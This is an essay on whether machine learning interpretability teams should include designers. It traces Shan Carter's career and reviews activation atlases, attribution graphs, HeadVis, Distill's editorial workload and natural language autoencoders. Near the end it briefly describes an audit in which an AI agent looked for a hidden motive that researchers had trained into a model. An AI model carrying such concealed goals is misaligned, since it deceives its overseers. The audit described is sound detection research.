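# Designers and visualization specialists in machine learning interpretability teams

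## Shan Carter's career and the claim drawn from it

Interpretability researchers in machine learning try to explain what a trained neural network computes internally. A network learns its own rules for tasks such as sorting photographs or completing sentences during training, and stores them as millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read the way one reads a program. Researchers look for structure in these numbers and then have to show other people what they found, often with a picture or an interactive diagram. Some people conclude that interpretability teams work faster and explain their results better when they include designers and visualization specialists. Their example is Shan Carter, who made election graphics at the New York Times before working on neural networks at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

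*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) examines how GoogLeNet, a network that assigns images to 1,000 categories, processes a photograph of a Labrador retriever. GoogLeNet works in layers, each with many detectors, and runs every detector at every position in the image. The number a detector produces at one position is an activation. Some detectors respond to something a person can recognize, such as a floppy ear, and a unit or direction of that kind is called a feature. To find out what a detector responds to, researchers use feature visualization, in which they adjust an image step by step to raise the detector's activation and then look at the result. (For language models, the term refers to a page of the texts on which a feature is active.) GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which differ slightly in the droop and length of the ear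 and in what surrounds it. A picture preserves these differences, which a verbal label would hide. Some units respond to a mixture of things, such as cats and cars.

Much of the evidence in this research is therefore visual, which makes a newspaper graphics editor a less odd recruit than it might seem.

### From election maps to neural networks

Carter was at the New York Times by May 2012, when the paper published an interactive electoral map. According to chartsnthings' *Shan Carter (and an army of others) share some sketches* (2012), a medium-sized team of reporters, editors, designers and developers built the map, and Carter developed much of the main visualization.

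That autumn Carter and Mike Bostock, both graphics editors at the paper, made an interactive guide to the ways either presidential candidate could win. Nine undecided states give 2⁹, or 512, possible outcomes. Rivas (2012) reported in *Obama Has 431 Ways to Win, Romney Has 76 Ways to Win* that Barack Obama won in 431 of them, Mitt Romney won in 76, and five were ties. Carter and Bostock settled early on a tree that splits in two at each state, and their account in OpenNews' *The NYT's Visual Election Outcome Explorer* credits Carter with the idea of collapsing parts of it. A branch needs no further splits once one candidate has enough electoral votes. They described the problem as keeping the small details while still summarizing the whole effectively. Showing what thousands of artificial neurons are doing presents much the same problem.

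The newsroom's way of working also resembled what advocates of embedded designers want. People who could draw, write code and check facts sat together and threw away most of their drafts. According to *Sketches for how Obama won re-election* (2012), one colleague produced at least 40 ideas for the Times's graphic on Obama's victory, and about ten graphics editors carried out the final plan overnight. Bostock and Carter made the main map.

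Carter's first articles with Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher, appeared in 2016. By March 2017 both were at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, and Nielsen's *Distill* (2017) introduced them as founding editors of a new online journal of the same name for interactive articles on machine learning. The journal ran until July 2021, when it announced a hiatus (Distill, 2021). In August 2017, *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter et al., 2017) described TensorFlow Playground, a web page where novices can experiment with a neural network without writing code.

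Carter was still at Google on March 6, 2019. Carter's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), the company's announcement of a new technique, gave the title "Software Engineer, Google AI". Olah had already left Google. Olah and Schubert's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, OpenAI's announcement of the same work, thanked Carter as a co-author at Google. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) listed Carter at OpenAI on March 10, 2020, so Carter moved sometime in the twelve months between. Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI was called Clarity. Carter's last move was to Anthropic, and Carter co-wrote the company's October 2023 interpretability paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*.

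### What Carter is credited with

Of the 21 Distill publications by Olah that ML Anthology's *Olah, Chris* lists, Carter is a co-author of twelve:

- 2016: *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*; *Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network*
- 2017: *Research Debt*
- 2018: *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*
- 2019: *Activation Atlas*
- 2020: *Zoom In*; *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*; *Curve Detectors*; *Understanding RL Vision*; *Thread: Circuits*
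- 2021: *Curve Circuits*; *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*

Carter also wrote an essay with Michael Nielsen, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017).

Some Distill articles end with a statement of who did what, including interface design, which a byline does not show. For *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), Olah did most of the writing and Carter illustrated. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had seven authors and a longer history. Alexander Mordvintsev built interface demonstrations in 2015, Olah generalized them in early 2017, and Katherine Ye and Ian Johnson built further pieces. Arvind Satyanarayan then made most of the final interfaces, with "extensive design input and polish from Shan."

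Carter had a different role in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), which describes activation atlases, maps of what an image model has learned to detect. According to the paper's contribution statement, Carter "wrote the majority of the article and performed most of the experiments," Johnson inspired the original idea, and Zan Armstrong helped with the interactive diagrams.

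Carter's strongest credit is for experiments and writing, and the explicit design credits are for illustration and for advice on interfaces that someone else mostly built. This complicates using Carter's career as an argument for hiring designers. A designer who works alongside researchers for long enough may become a researcher, but Carter was already programming large interactive projects in 2012 and held an engineer's title at Google. A manager who hired a designer without those skills should not expect the same result.

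### The claim and the evidence it would need

Others argue from Carter's career that interpretability teams should include designers. Carter's published essays come close to this argument but don't quite make it. A summary of the essay with Nielsen, reprinted alongside *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs*, describes interfaces to a model's internal representations as new tools for reasoning. *Research Debt* argues that the field should recognize the "research distiller", a person who digests and explains results, as a role equal to the theorist or the experimentalist.

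*Research Debt* sets a demanding standard for the role. Olah and Carter argue that explaining an idea well often means transforming it, which can take as much understanding as the original discovery, and that a field therefore cannot hand the job to less skilled non-experts. Their argument counts against bringing in a designer at the end to tidy the figures, and equally against including one from the start who never learns the science.

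The conclusion that people draw from Carter's career contains three claims, which can be true or false separately.

One claim is that **interfaces speed discovery**. A good test would give two groups of researchers the same question, one with a purpose-built interface and the other with ordinary plots and code, and measure how long each takes to reach a result that a separate experiment confirms. A documented case in which researchers noticed something unexpected in an interface and then confirmed it by other means would be weaker but still useful evidence. A paper can contain a beautiful interface and an important finding without establishing that one led to the other.

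Another is that **interfaces improve communication**. Olah and Carter use arithmetic to explain why they expect large gains. They use the term "research debt" for the effort readers have to make when a field explains its results poorly. If N researchers all want to follow one another's work, each spends effort *a* explaining their own work and effort *b* understanding each colleague's, so each person's total effort grows roughly as *a* + *bN*. As the group gets bigger, it becomes more worthwhile to increase *a* in order to reduce *b*. Olah and Carter estimate that saving one second for each of 100,000 readers saves about 30 hours in total.

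The arithmetic shows why better explanations would be worth paying for, but not whether a given interface lowers *b*. To find that out, someone has to ask readers questions about the model and check their answers. Page views and praise are poor substitutes, because an attractive diagram can leave people confident and wrong. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues raised this danger about their own work, writing that an interface should not lead users to incorrect conclusions that it never states.

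Only the last claim, that the specialist should be an embedded designer who works in the research team from the start of a project, bears on hiring, and it is the hardest to support. Testing it would require comparing teams of similar ability: one with an embedded designer, one that brings in a designer at the end, and one whose researchers build their own interfaces with shared software. The comparison should also account for the designer's salary, which could pay for another researcher instead. Nobody is likely to run that experiment. A record of what a team produced before and after a designer joined would be weaker evidence but much easier to get.

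There is still a reasonable argument for embedding. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues complained that machine learning researchers had developed powerful methods but neglected interfaces, while researchers in human-computer interaction had built rich interfaces without engaging deeply with the methods. An obvious remedy is to put both kinds of people on one project, and their own project is a fair example of this working. Satyanarayan came from data visualization and human-computer interaction, as Distill (2018) noted when he joined its editors. Besides building interfaces, he helped develop the article's central framing and worked with Olah on its "grammar", a systematic way to list the interfaces one could build. A designer who joined after the ideas were settled could not have made those contributions. But Satyanarayan was a visiting researcher, according to his and Olah's Google announcement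 of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), so the case at most supports embedding a designer for the length of a project. It does not show that a team needs a permanent post.

### Other explanations for the same success

Carter's colleagues at Google and OpenAI were unusually capable researchers and engineers, and they may have succeeded without him. Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert wrote most of Lucid, the library that produced the feature visualizations in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Mordvintsev's first interface demonstrations also predate Carter's earliest articles with Olah. Each paper had so many strong contributors that it is difficult to say how much any one of them added.

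Olah makes the claim especially hard to assess, because Olah has both research and design skills. Nielsen credited both founding editors of Distill with extensive experience making visual and explanatory material. Nine of the 21 publications in ML Anthology's list do not have Carter as an author, including *Feature Visualization* (2017) and *Visualizing Weights* (2021), which are both entirely about visualization. Carter may have helped informally with some of the nine. Still, they suggest that a researcher who can design may do much of what people credit to a designer on the team. Carter's influence is hard to separate from Olah's, since Carter joined OpenAI after Olah did and both later worked at Anthropic.

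Another problem is that people know about Carter because the papers did well. If a designer had spent two years with an interpretability group whose work came to nothing, nobody would now cite that career as a lesson about hiring. Without some count of such failures, one success cannot show how often adding a designer to an interpretability group works.

### How typical the path is

A few other people have moved from visualization into interpretability, and Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas are the best-known pair. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Martin Wattenberg*, he did research and development at SmartMoney.com, including some of the earliest interactive journalism, and then led IBM's Visual Communication Lab with Viégas. The two founded a visualization studio, Flowing Media, then joined Google and later co-founded People + AI Research (PAIR) there. They now lead a lab at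 Harvard whose researchers built a dashboard that displays a chatbot's internal assumptions about its user, such as age, gender and class.

They resemble Carter, but Wattenberg has a doctorate in mathematics, and both have spent much of their careers running their own research groups. Their example shows that visualization can be a good route into interpretability research, but it is weaker evidence about whether a group led by someone else should hire a designer. Adam Pearce is a closer match to Carter. He made news graphics at Bloomberg and the New York Times before working at PAIR and then on interpretability at Anthropic.

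These careers are not independent. Wattenberg and Viégas co-authored the TensorFlow Playground paper with Carter, Pearce worked in the group that Wattenberg and Viégas founded, and Pearce and Carter both went on to work at Anthropic. Most of the sample consists of a handful of people who worked for the same few employers, in several cases together.

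## Interfaces used as research instruments

Three papers on whether interfaces speed discovery give enough detail to follow what the researchers saw on the screen, how they checked it and what they missed. One, from 2019, maps an image model, and the other two, from 2025 and 2026, are about language models.

### A map of an image model

Before activation atlases, researchers could visualize how GoogLeNet responded to one photograph, or what one of its detectors responded to. Neither gives an overview, because one photograph draws on a small part of what the network has learned and detectors rarely act alone. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares detectors to the letters of the alphabet, which tell a learner less about English than its common words do. An atlas shows the combinations of detectors that occur often. Building one takes four steps:

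1. Collect activations. Run one million training photographs through the network and, at a chosen layer, record every detector's activation at one random position in each photograph. Each record is a list of perhaps 512 numbers.
2. Lay the lists out in two dimensions. An algorithm such as UMAP turns each list into a point on a flat map and tries to keep similar lists close together.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average all the lists that fall within each cell.
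4. Use feature visualization to generate an image for each cell from its average.

The result is a sheet of small synthetic pictures. In a middle layer, the pictures change from animal heads to fur, then to legs standing on ground, then to beaches and open water. The researchers also estimated which of the network's categories each cell supports. They multiplied each activation by the rate at which a category's score rises with it, added up the products, and averaged the totals within the cell.

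These estimates let them compare two categories directly. When they compared "great white shark" with "grey whale", they noticed a picture on the shark side that resembled a shark's white teeth and pink mouth but also the red stitching on a baseball. In the atlas for a late layer, the same detector supported several kinds of ball, especially "baseball". If the network used one detector for both sharks and baseballs, pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a whale should push the classification toward "shark". With a small baseball added, the network did classify the photograph as "great white shark", but with a larger one the classification changed to "baseball".

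Because one doctored photograph is weak evidence, the researchers tested ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 training images from the relevant category. The patches changed the network's classification to the predicted category in about 40% of images, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size for each image. They also compared each patch with a square of random noise to check whether it worked merely by covering part of the animal. Patches that an algorithm optimizes to fool a network work much more reliably. But people worked these patches out by looking at a map, so their success is good evidence that the map showed something true about the network.

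Averaging can also hide a feature on the map if the grid cells are the wrong size, and a different layout algorithm or setting can produce a different map. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two loses most of the information about how detectors combine. Maps of two layers are hard to compare because similar features appear in unrelated places, and maps of two slightly different models are just as hard to compare. For that reason, the researchers called atlases inadequate for helping people improve a model. They had also tried standard clustering algorithms in place of the grid, but rejected them partly because the resulting pictures looked worse and were harder to interpret. This design decision affected what people could later find in the atlas.

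### Making a language model's computation readable

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as a language model predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word). The team worked at Anthropic and studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model with 18 layers. Carter is a co-author, and Adam Pearce, the former news graphics developer, is a core contributor.

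A language model's individual neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for them, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are easier to recognize. A graph has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt and each likely output, plus "error nodes" for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. Each arrow has a value equal to the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by the strength of the connection. The values of the arrows leading into a feature add up to its total input.

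Nobody can read the raw graph. Around a hundred features are active at every token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The first remedy is pruning, in which a program removes the nodes that had little influence on the output. It scales the arrows into each node so that their absolute sizes sum to 1 and puts them in a matrix *A*. It then adds up the paths of every length:

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

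Each entry of *B* is the combined strength of all the paths from one node to another, where a path's strength is the product of its arrows' weights. The program keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then trims the arrows in a similar way. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behavior by 20%.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the 80% threshold is arbitrary. For one prompt about an acronym, it left 55 nodes in the graph, while a looser threshold left 236 and a stricter one left 27. The smaller graphs are easier to read but explain less. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from identified sources, was 0.87 for the largest graph, 0.70 for the default and 0.58 for the smallest.

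Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers built an interactive view. Clicking on a feature shows its strongest inputs and outputs, along with the texts on which it is most active. The user can pin interesting features to a separate panel and merge similar ones into a supernode, shown as a single box. In one example, the model had to complete the acronym of the made-up "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts and capitalizations. The researchers merged them into one supernode because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym.

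Ameisen and colleagues describe finding "abstractions and interfaces that manage the cognitive load" as one of the fundamental challenges of interpretability, so they treat interface design as part of the research. They concede that grouping features by hand is "labor-intensive and likely loses information", but none of the automated methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how much of the model's behavior their final, simplified diagrams account for, partly because they deliberately omitted necessary but boring features. They left readers to judge whether the groups were sensible.

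### How the model adds 36 and 59

The prompt "36+59=" shows what the researchers could learn this way and where they went wrong. In the simplified graph, Claude 3.5 Haiku works on the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths:

- **Last digit.** Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for "sum ends in 5".
- **Approximate size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 59 activate others for rough sums, and these lead to a feature for "sum is about 92".

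The paths then meet in a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

The graph is only a hypothesis, since the substitute may reach the right answer by a different route from the model. To test it, the researchers forced the activations of one supernode to negative values in the real model and recorded what happened to the others. Suppressing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path but left the path for size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the 8 might come from 9 + 9, which ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the match with 9 + 9 may be a coincidence. Suppressing the features for approximate size had the opposite effect, leaving the last-digit path intact. The experiments therefore give better support for two separate paths than for any explanation of the exact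 wrong answers.

The researchers needed correct feature labels to get this far, but at first they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature. They normally label a feature by reading texts on which it is active, and here they relied on such texts alone. Adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 always gives an answer ending in 5, so every example fit both labels. Sums such as 37 + 58 would have distinguished the two, because the answer ends in 5 but the "6 + 9" feature is inactive. For the same reason, such sums never appear among texts on which the feature is active.

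The researchers caught the error with a different plot. They ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a 100 × 100 grid, with one number along each axis. A "sum ends in 5" feature appears as diagonal stripes, because additions with the same sum, such as 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and 8 + 7, lie on one diagonal. A "6 + 9" feature appears as separate dots ten squares apart, at 6 + 9, 16 + 9, 6 + 19 and so on. An ideal "sum ends in 5" feature would fill 1,000 of the 10,000 squares, and an ideal "6 + 9" feature would fill at most 200, even if it accepted the numbers in either order.

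The wrong label would have removed a step from the explanation. A feature that reads the two numbers directly adds a contribution from the first, *u*(*a*), to a contribution from the second, *v*(*b*), and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose it is supposed to detect sums equal to 5. It has to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 and inactive for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. But both pairs of problems use the same four contributions:

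[*u*(1) + *v*(4)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(3)] = [*u*(1) + *v*(3)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(4)]

If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature will be active for a wrong sum. The model needs an intermediate step, which features like "6 + 9" provide.

This is a strong example of a better display correcting a scientific mistake, but a weaker argument for hiring designers. The researchers took the idea for the plots from Nikankin and colleagues, who had used them to study how neurons do arithmetic. The method also requires listing every possible input, which is rarely possible outside arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be much less reliable for features that can't be plotted on a grid, such as the many involved in refusing a request.

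Some information is missing from the graphs themselves, so a better interface could not show it. A language model's attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones, and the method takes as given which words each head draws on. When the researchers asked a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

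### Looking at attention heads

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for studying attention heads. When a head processes a word, it gives each earlier word a weight that determines how much information it takes from that word. The tool colors sample texts by these weights and lists the words that receive the most attention. It also plots the head's activations so researchers can see whether they cluster, and breaks a single weight down into the pairs of features responsible for it.

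For one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lists consisted mostly of places, with some people and sports teams. The sample texts were confusing. In one, the head attended from the basketball team "Knicks" to the player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team Kidd is better known for. This made the researchers suspect that the head picks out things that do not belong. To check, they typed in their own sentences and found that the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

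To test this systematically, the researchers generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are all in a certain country when one of them is not. The head gave the foreign city the most weight of the five in 98% of the sentences, compared with 20% expected by chance. To find the cause, the researchers examined the numbers the head computes. It turns the later word into a "query" and each earlier word into a "key", and gives more weight to earlier words whose keys match the query more closely. On a scale from −1 to 1, a country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of foreign cities. Before the head transformed them, countries and their own cities had been mildly similar, at 0.17.

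Many ordinary texts fitted the pattern badly or were not about places at all, so it did not explain everything the head does. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", which seems to make no sense. The colored text alone could not have explained this, but the breakdown by features showed an Ivory Coast feature paired with a Zambian feature at the word "a". An earlier head had copied the Zambian feature there from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, so a country other than Zambia usually kept only part of the effect.

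The tool's main views were misleading about another head. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and this head attends from the second token to the first. In both the colored texts and the feature breakdowns, it appeared to do this for every year in the range. The researchers then took one sentence, changed only the year, and found that the head responds strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

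Luger and colleagues made less progress on an attention head that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, the kind of task that attribution graphs had failed to explain. The head seems to have a more general role, finding whatever content the model has marked as relevant. They could not state this idea precisely enough to test it across many texts, and they call it their best guess.

HeadVis has eight authors, all at Anthropic. The paper does not give their job titles or identify any of them as a design specialist, and neither Carter nor Pearce is among them. Someone with design experience may have helped without being an author, and the team could draw on years of earlier interfaces at the company. But as far as the published record shows, a team with no embedded designer made a useful research interface. This supports the claim that interfaces help research, but counts somewhat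 against the claim that specialists have to make them.

### Use without a comparison

Researchers elsewhere have taken up both language model tools. In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of publicly available models, with an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models (Anthropic, 2025). Groups at several organizations have since replicated the method, according to Neuronpedia. By June 2026, the site also offered HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). In *headvis*, the public code for the tool, Anthropic includes only an outline of the part that handles typed-in sentences and suggests having Claude write the rest.

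People who adopt a research tool usually expect it to be useful, but we can't tell from adoption alone how much time it saves. None of the three papers includes a comparison team or a record of how long a finding took. Luger and colleagues say that some of their results would have been "much more difficult" to reach without the feature breakdowns and the view that links one head to another. They are well placed to judge this, although the tool is their own.

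A short script could run the decisive tests without a special interface, whether that meant pasting baseballs onto 1,000 pictures of whales, generating 185 sentences about cities, or trying every year from 1000 to 1999. The interface helped earlier, by giving someone a reason to try a baseball or a foreign city. The claim about speed depends on how long the same researchers would have taken to think of those tests without the interface, which nobody has measured.

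## What Distill showed about the cost of design work

From 2016 to 2021, the journal Distill, which Carter helped found and edit, gave design help to researchers who wanted to explain machine learning better. Its editors wrote about how long the help took, when it came too late and why they stopped giving it, though the journal wasn't set up to test whether research teams need designers.

### A journal to win credit for explanations

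Distill launched on March 20, 2017, and two days later it published *Research Debt*, which explains the problem Distill's founders wanted to fix. Olah and Carter compare a research field to a mountain. Each generation adds rocks to the top, so each newcomer has a longer climb. They adapted the term from "technical debt", which programmers use for a shortcut that saves time now but creates more work later. In research, the shortcut is to publish an idea in its first rough form and move on. The researchers may have a clearer version that they never publish, or nobody may have thought the idea through. As the field grows, people cope by following a narrower range of work and find it harder to build on one another's results.

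Olah and Carter doubted that many researchers keep their work obscure on purpose. They thought that plenty of people wanted to write better explanations, but that doing so took time away from new results. Anyone who tried to specialize in explanation lacked a career path, a place to train and role models. Olah and Carter thought the underlying problem was that other researchers did not regard explanation as a real contribution.

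The founders hoped that a journal would change this. On Distill's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, they complained that people who made interactive articles often had to write a conventional paper as well to get any credit. Distill offered the usual marks of academic publishing, such as peer review and a Google Scholar listing, along with $10,000 prizes. If institutions counted interactive articles as real publications, more researchers would be able to make them. Nielsen reported at the launch that Carter and Olah had also promised to help authors with visual and interactive elements.

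Authors needed the help because Distill's standard was high. Distill warned in its submission guidelines that an article often took more than 100 hours, and reviewers judged each article's communication and design as well as its science.

### The hours behind each article

By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers, which had attracted more than a million readers and averaged 23 citations each. The editors had known from the start that most researchers lacked the design skills for such articles, so they coached authors through them. The coaching could take 20 to 80 hours per article, and the editors did it unpaid, on top of their research jobs. They took on far more than they could handle, some authors had a slow and indecisive review, and the journal dropped its mentorship policy.

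Twelve articles at 20 to 80 hours each add up to 240 to 960 hours, or roughly 6 to 24 weeks of full-time work. The total could be lower, because the editors wrote some of the articles themselves, or higher, because they also coached authors whose articles never appeared. Either way, one suitable salaried person could probably have done the work part-time in the 17 months after the launch. The editors' exhaustion shows that volunteers could not keep this up, but a well-funded lab might still be able to pay someone to do it.

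Distill's editors singled out Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works*, about a technique that speeds up training by carrying part of each step over into the next. While turning a mental picture of the technique into an interactive diagram, Goh discovered that the picture was incomplete. This is a small piece of evidence that building an interface can lead to a discovery as well as a clearer explanation, although Goh was both the researcher and the designer.

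In July 2021, Distill's editors announced that they would stop accepting new articles. They wrote that some early articles had required more than 50 hours of help with diagrams, writing style and the overall explanation, about as much work as writing a short article themselves. They had since cut back, but each article still took a lot of work, and several volunteers had burned out. The editors blamed unrealistic standards and conflicting duties, such as coaching authors whose work they might then have to reject.

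Distill's editors had also stopped believing that publishing interactive work in a journal would get it taken seriously. They now thought that more liberal institutions took good interactive work seriously wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones didn't even when a journal published it. In their view, the main bottleneck was the effort that such articles take and "the unusual combination of scientific and design expertise required." This judgment drew on years of experience, but the editors gave no figures for how many submissions failed because of poor design, and they had no way to count the researchers who never submitted.

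Whom a lab should hire also depends on whether one person needs both design and research expertise. If so, the lab should look for researchers who can design, or designers willing to learn the science. If a group can combine the two, ordinary specialists will do. Oderinwale (2025) takes the second view in *Distilling Research at Scale*, writing that each Distill piece required a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. That doesn't fit every article, since Goh was both a researcher and a designer. To save authors from starting from scratch, Oderinwale mainly proposes a stock of reusable interactive diagrams rather than hiring.

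### Early help and shared authorship

Two of the editors' complaints support including a designer from the start. Their advice often came too late because authors had settled the foundations of an article before submitting it. Editors who got deeply involved sometimes did enough work to count as authors, and authors offered to add their names. The editors thought this would have been fair for tens of hours of work, but an editor who became an author couldn't impartially decide whether to publish the article. A designer on the team can influence the project early and accept credit without having to judge the result.

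However, an outside adviser could also start early, so early design work does not require a permanent post. The editors were also researchers, so it is hard to tell from their experience how much a designer with no background in machine learning would have helped by joining early.

Distill's editors recommended that most authors publish their own articles on standalone websites, with Distill's free template if they liked, and ask colleagues for comments. They thought informal review was often faster and more constructive, because authors have a reason to organize it quickly and reviewers want to help someone they know. The editors did not suggest that labs hire designers, but this is only weak evidence against hiring, because they were deciding whether to keep running a journal. Self-publication mainly solves the editors' problem, since they no longer have to coach authors or accept and reject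 papers. It doesn't help authors who can't design good diagrams.

### Too many articles by insiders

In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), the publishing executive Kent Anderson criticized Distill, suggesting that it was an undeclared Google house journal. Anderson counted 26 authors across ten publications, 21 of them at Google. He also counted 12 of the 26 as editors, but these were only three people, counted once for each article they co-wrote (Olah six times, Carter five times and Satyanarayan once). Authorship was still concentrated, since Olah had co-written six of the ten. Google owned the journal's web domain, and Anderson could find no record of the independent organization that the founders said they had set up.

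In 2018, the editors replied to the general criticism by describing conflicts of interest as typical of a small, young field and setting out a procedure for handling them. Editors could take no part in reviewing their own papers. An outside researcher would handle the review instead, and the journal would name that researcher if it published the article. In 2021, the editors went further and defended their own articles as a strength of Distill. They argued that few people were interested in this kind of work, so it was natural that some of those people both edited the journal and wrote for it. They had declined to publish several valuable articles by editors because of how it would look.

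That is a reasonable explanation for why the same names kept appearing, but it doesn't show how independent the journal was from Google. It also fits the editors' view that the necessary skills are rare, but favoritism would have produced the same pattern, so the bylines alone can't confirm that view. Because so many of the early authors worked at one very large company, their articles are a poor guide to what an ordinary research group could produce, with or without a designer.

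### Cheaper to build, still hard to choose

When Distill closed, somebody usually had to program an interactive diagram by hand. AI can now write much of that code. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) wrote in Neuronpedia's April newsletter, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, that building an interpretability tool is "often a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt." They did not itemize the costs, but they see many such tools, and the newsletter describes several new ones.

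Anthropic made the same assumption when it left parts of HeadVis for Claude to write. However, Luger and colleagues' outlines for those parts specify which quantities to compute, how to sort the sample texts and the exact format of the finished display. Claude has to write code that fits a particular model, without deciding what a researcher should look at.

Deciding what to display can depend on knowing the science. Neuronpedia worked with OpenAI on a display for a language model trained only on Python code. The standard page for a neuron shows the texts where its activation is highest. In this model, strongly negative activations are also meaningful, so the team made a page that shows both ends. One neuron was most positive on the keyword "for" and most negative on the function "sorted". The usual software for labeling neurons also produced useless descriptions such as "snippets of code",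 so Lin and colleagues wrote a version for Python that gave labels like "for loop and its iterable". An AI model could have programmed the standard page, but that page would have hidden part of what the neuron does.

The *SciVisAgentBench* tests give some evidence of how well AI agents make scientific visualizations when someone else has set the task. In *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization* (2026), the coding agents Codex and Claude Code completed 100% and 96% of 15 tasks, but their overall scores were only about 69 and 66, so completing a task did not guarantee a good visualization. These results date from April 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

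Evidence on whether AI can replace a designer's judgment is harder to find. *Design Reflections on Transition to LLM-Aided Novel Visualizations* (2026) is the account of one designer who has blogged about new ways to visualize text since 2013. Trying out an idea used to mean writing a small program, and AI has reduced the effort at every stage from the first concept to validation. But this designer already had years of practice choosing which ideas to try.

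*Towards Effective Generation of Interactive Visualizations with Vibe Coding* (2026) covers more people, with 78 participants recruited from universities. Each had a week to build an interactive visualization with AI coding tools. In their usual work, 21 relied almost entirely on AI, while 54 used it to support a framework and logic of their own. All of them had backgrounds in computer science and already knew about interactive visualizations, and nobody worked without AI, so the study can't show how much of that knowledge AI makes unnecessary.

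Tools that are easy to build also create new work. Lin and colleagues complained that the many new interpretability tools were hard to find and badly organized, and they launched a catalogue that depends on human contributors and editors. They highlighted a tool by Michael Kenney, whose background includes the physical sciences, that applies a method from systems biology to attribution graphs. They guessed that this kind of borrowing is what AI research agents are least likely to try for now.

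### Explanations in words

AI may also reduce the need for visual interfaces by describing a model's activations in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that trained researchers have to interpret the output of attribution graphs and similar tools. A natural language autoencoder instead produces a few short paragraphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) calls this a convenient interface that people can read without inspecting sample texts or tracing a graph.

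The method uses two more copies of the language model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes an explanation. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to recover the activation. Both first learn from summaries that Claude writes of ordinary texts, and then train together to make the reconstruction more accurate. If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation, the score is

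1 − (mean of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (mean of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Some of the explanations have been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched. This led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another test, an AI agent had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% with other interpretability tools. The agent read the text, so there was no human viewer to design for.

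Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Similarly, a coat-check ticket identifies a coat without describing it.

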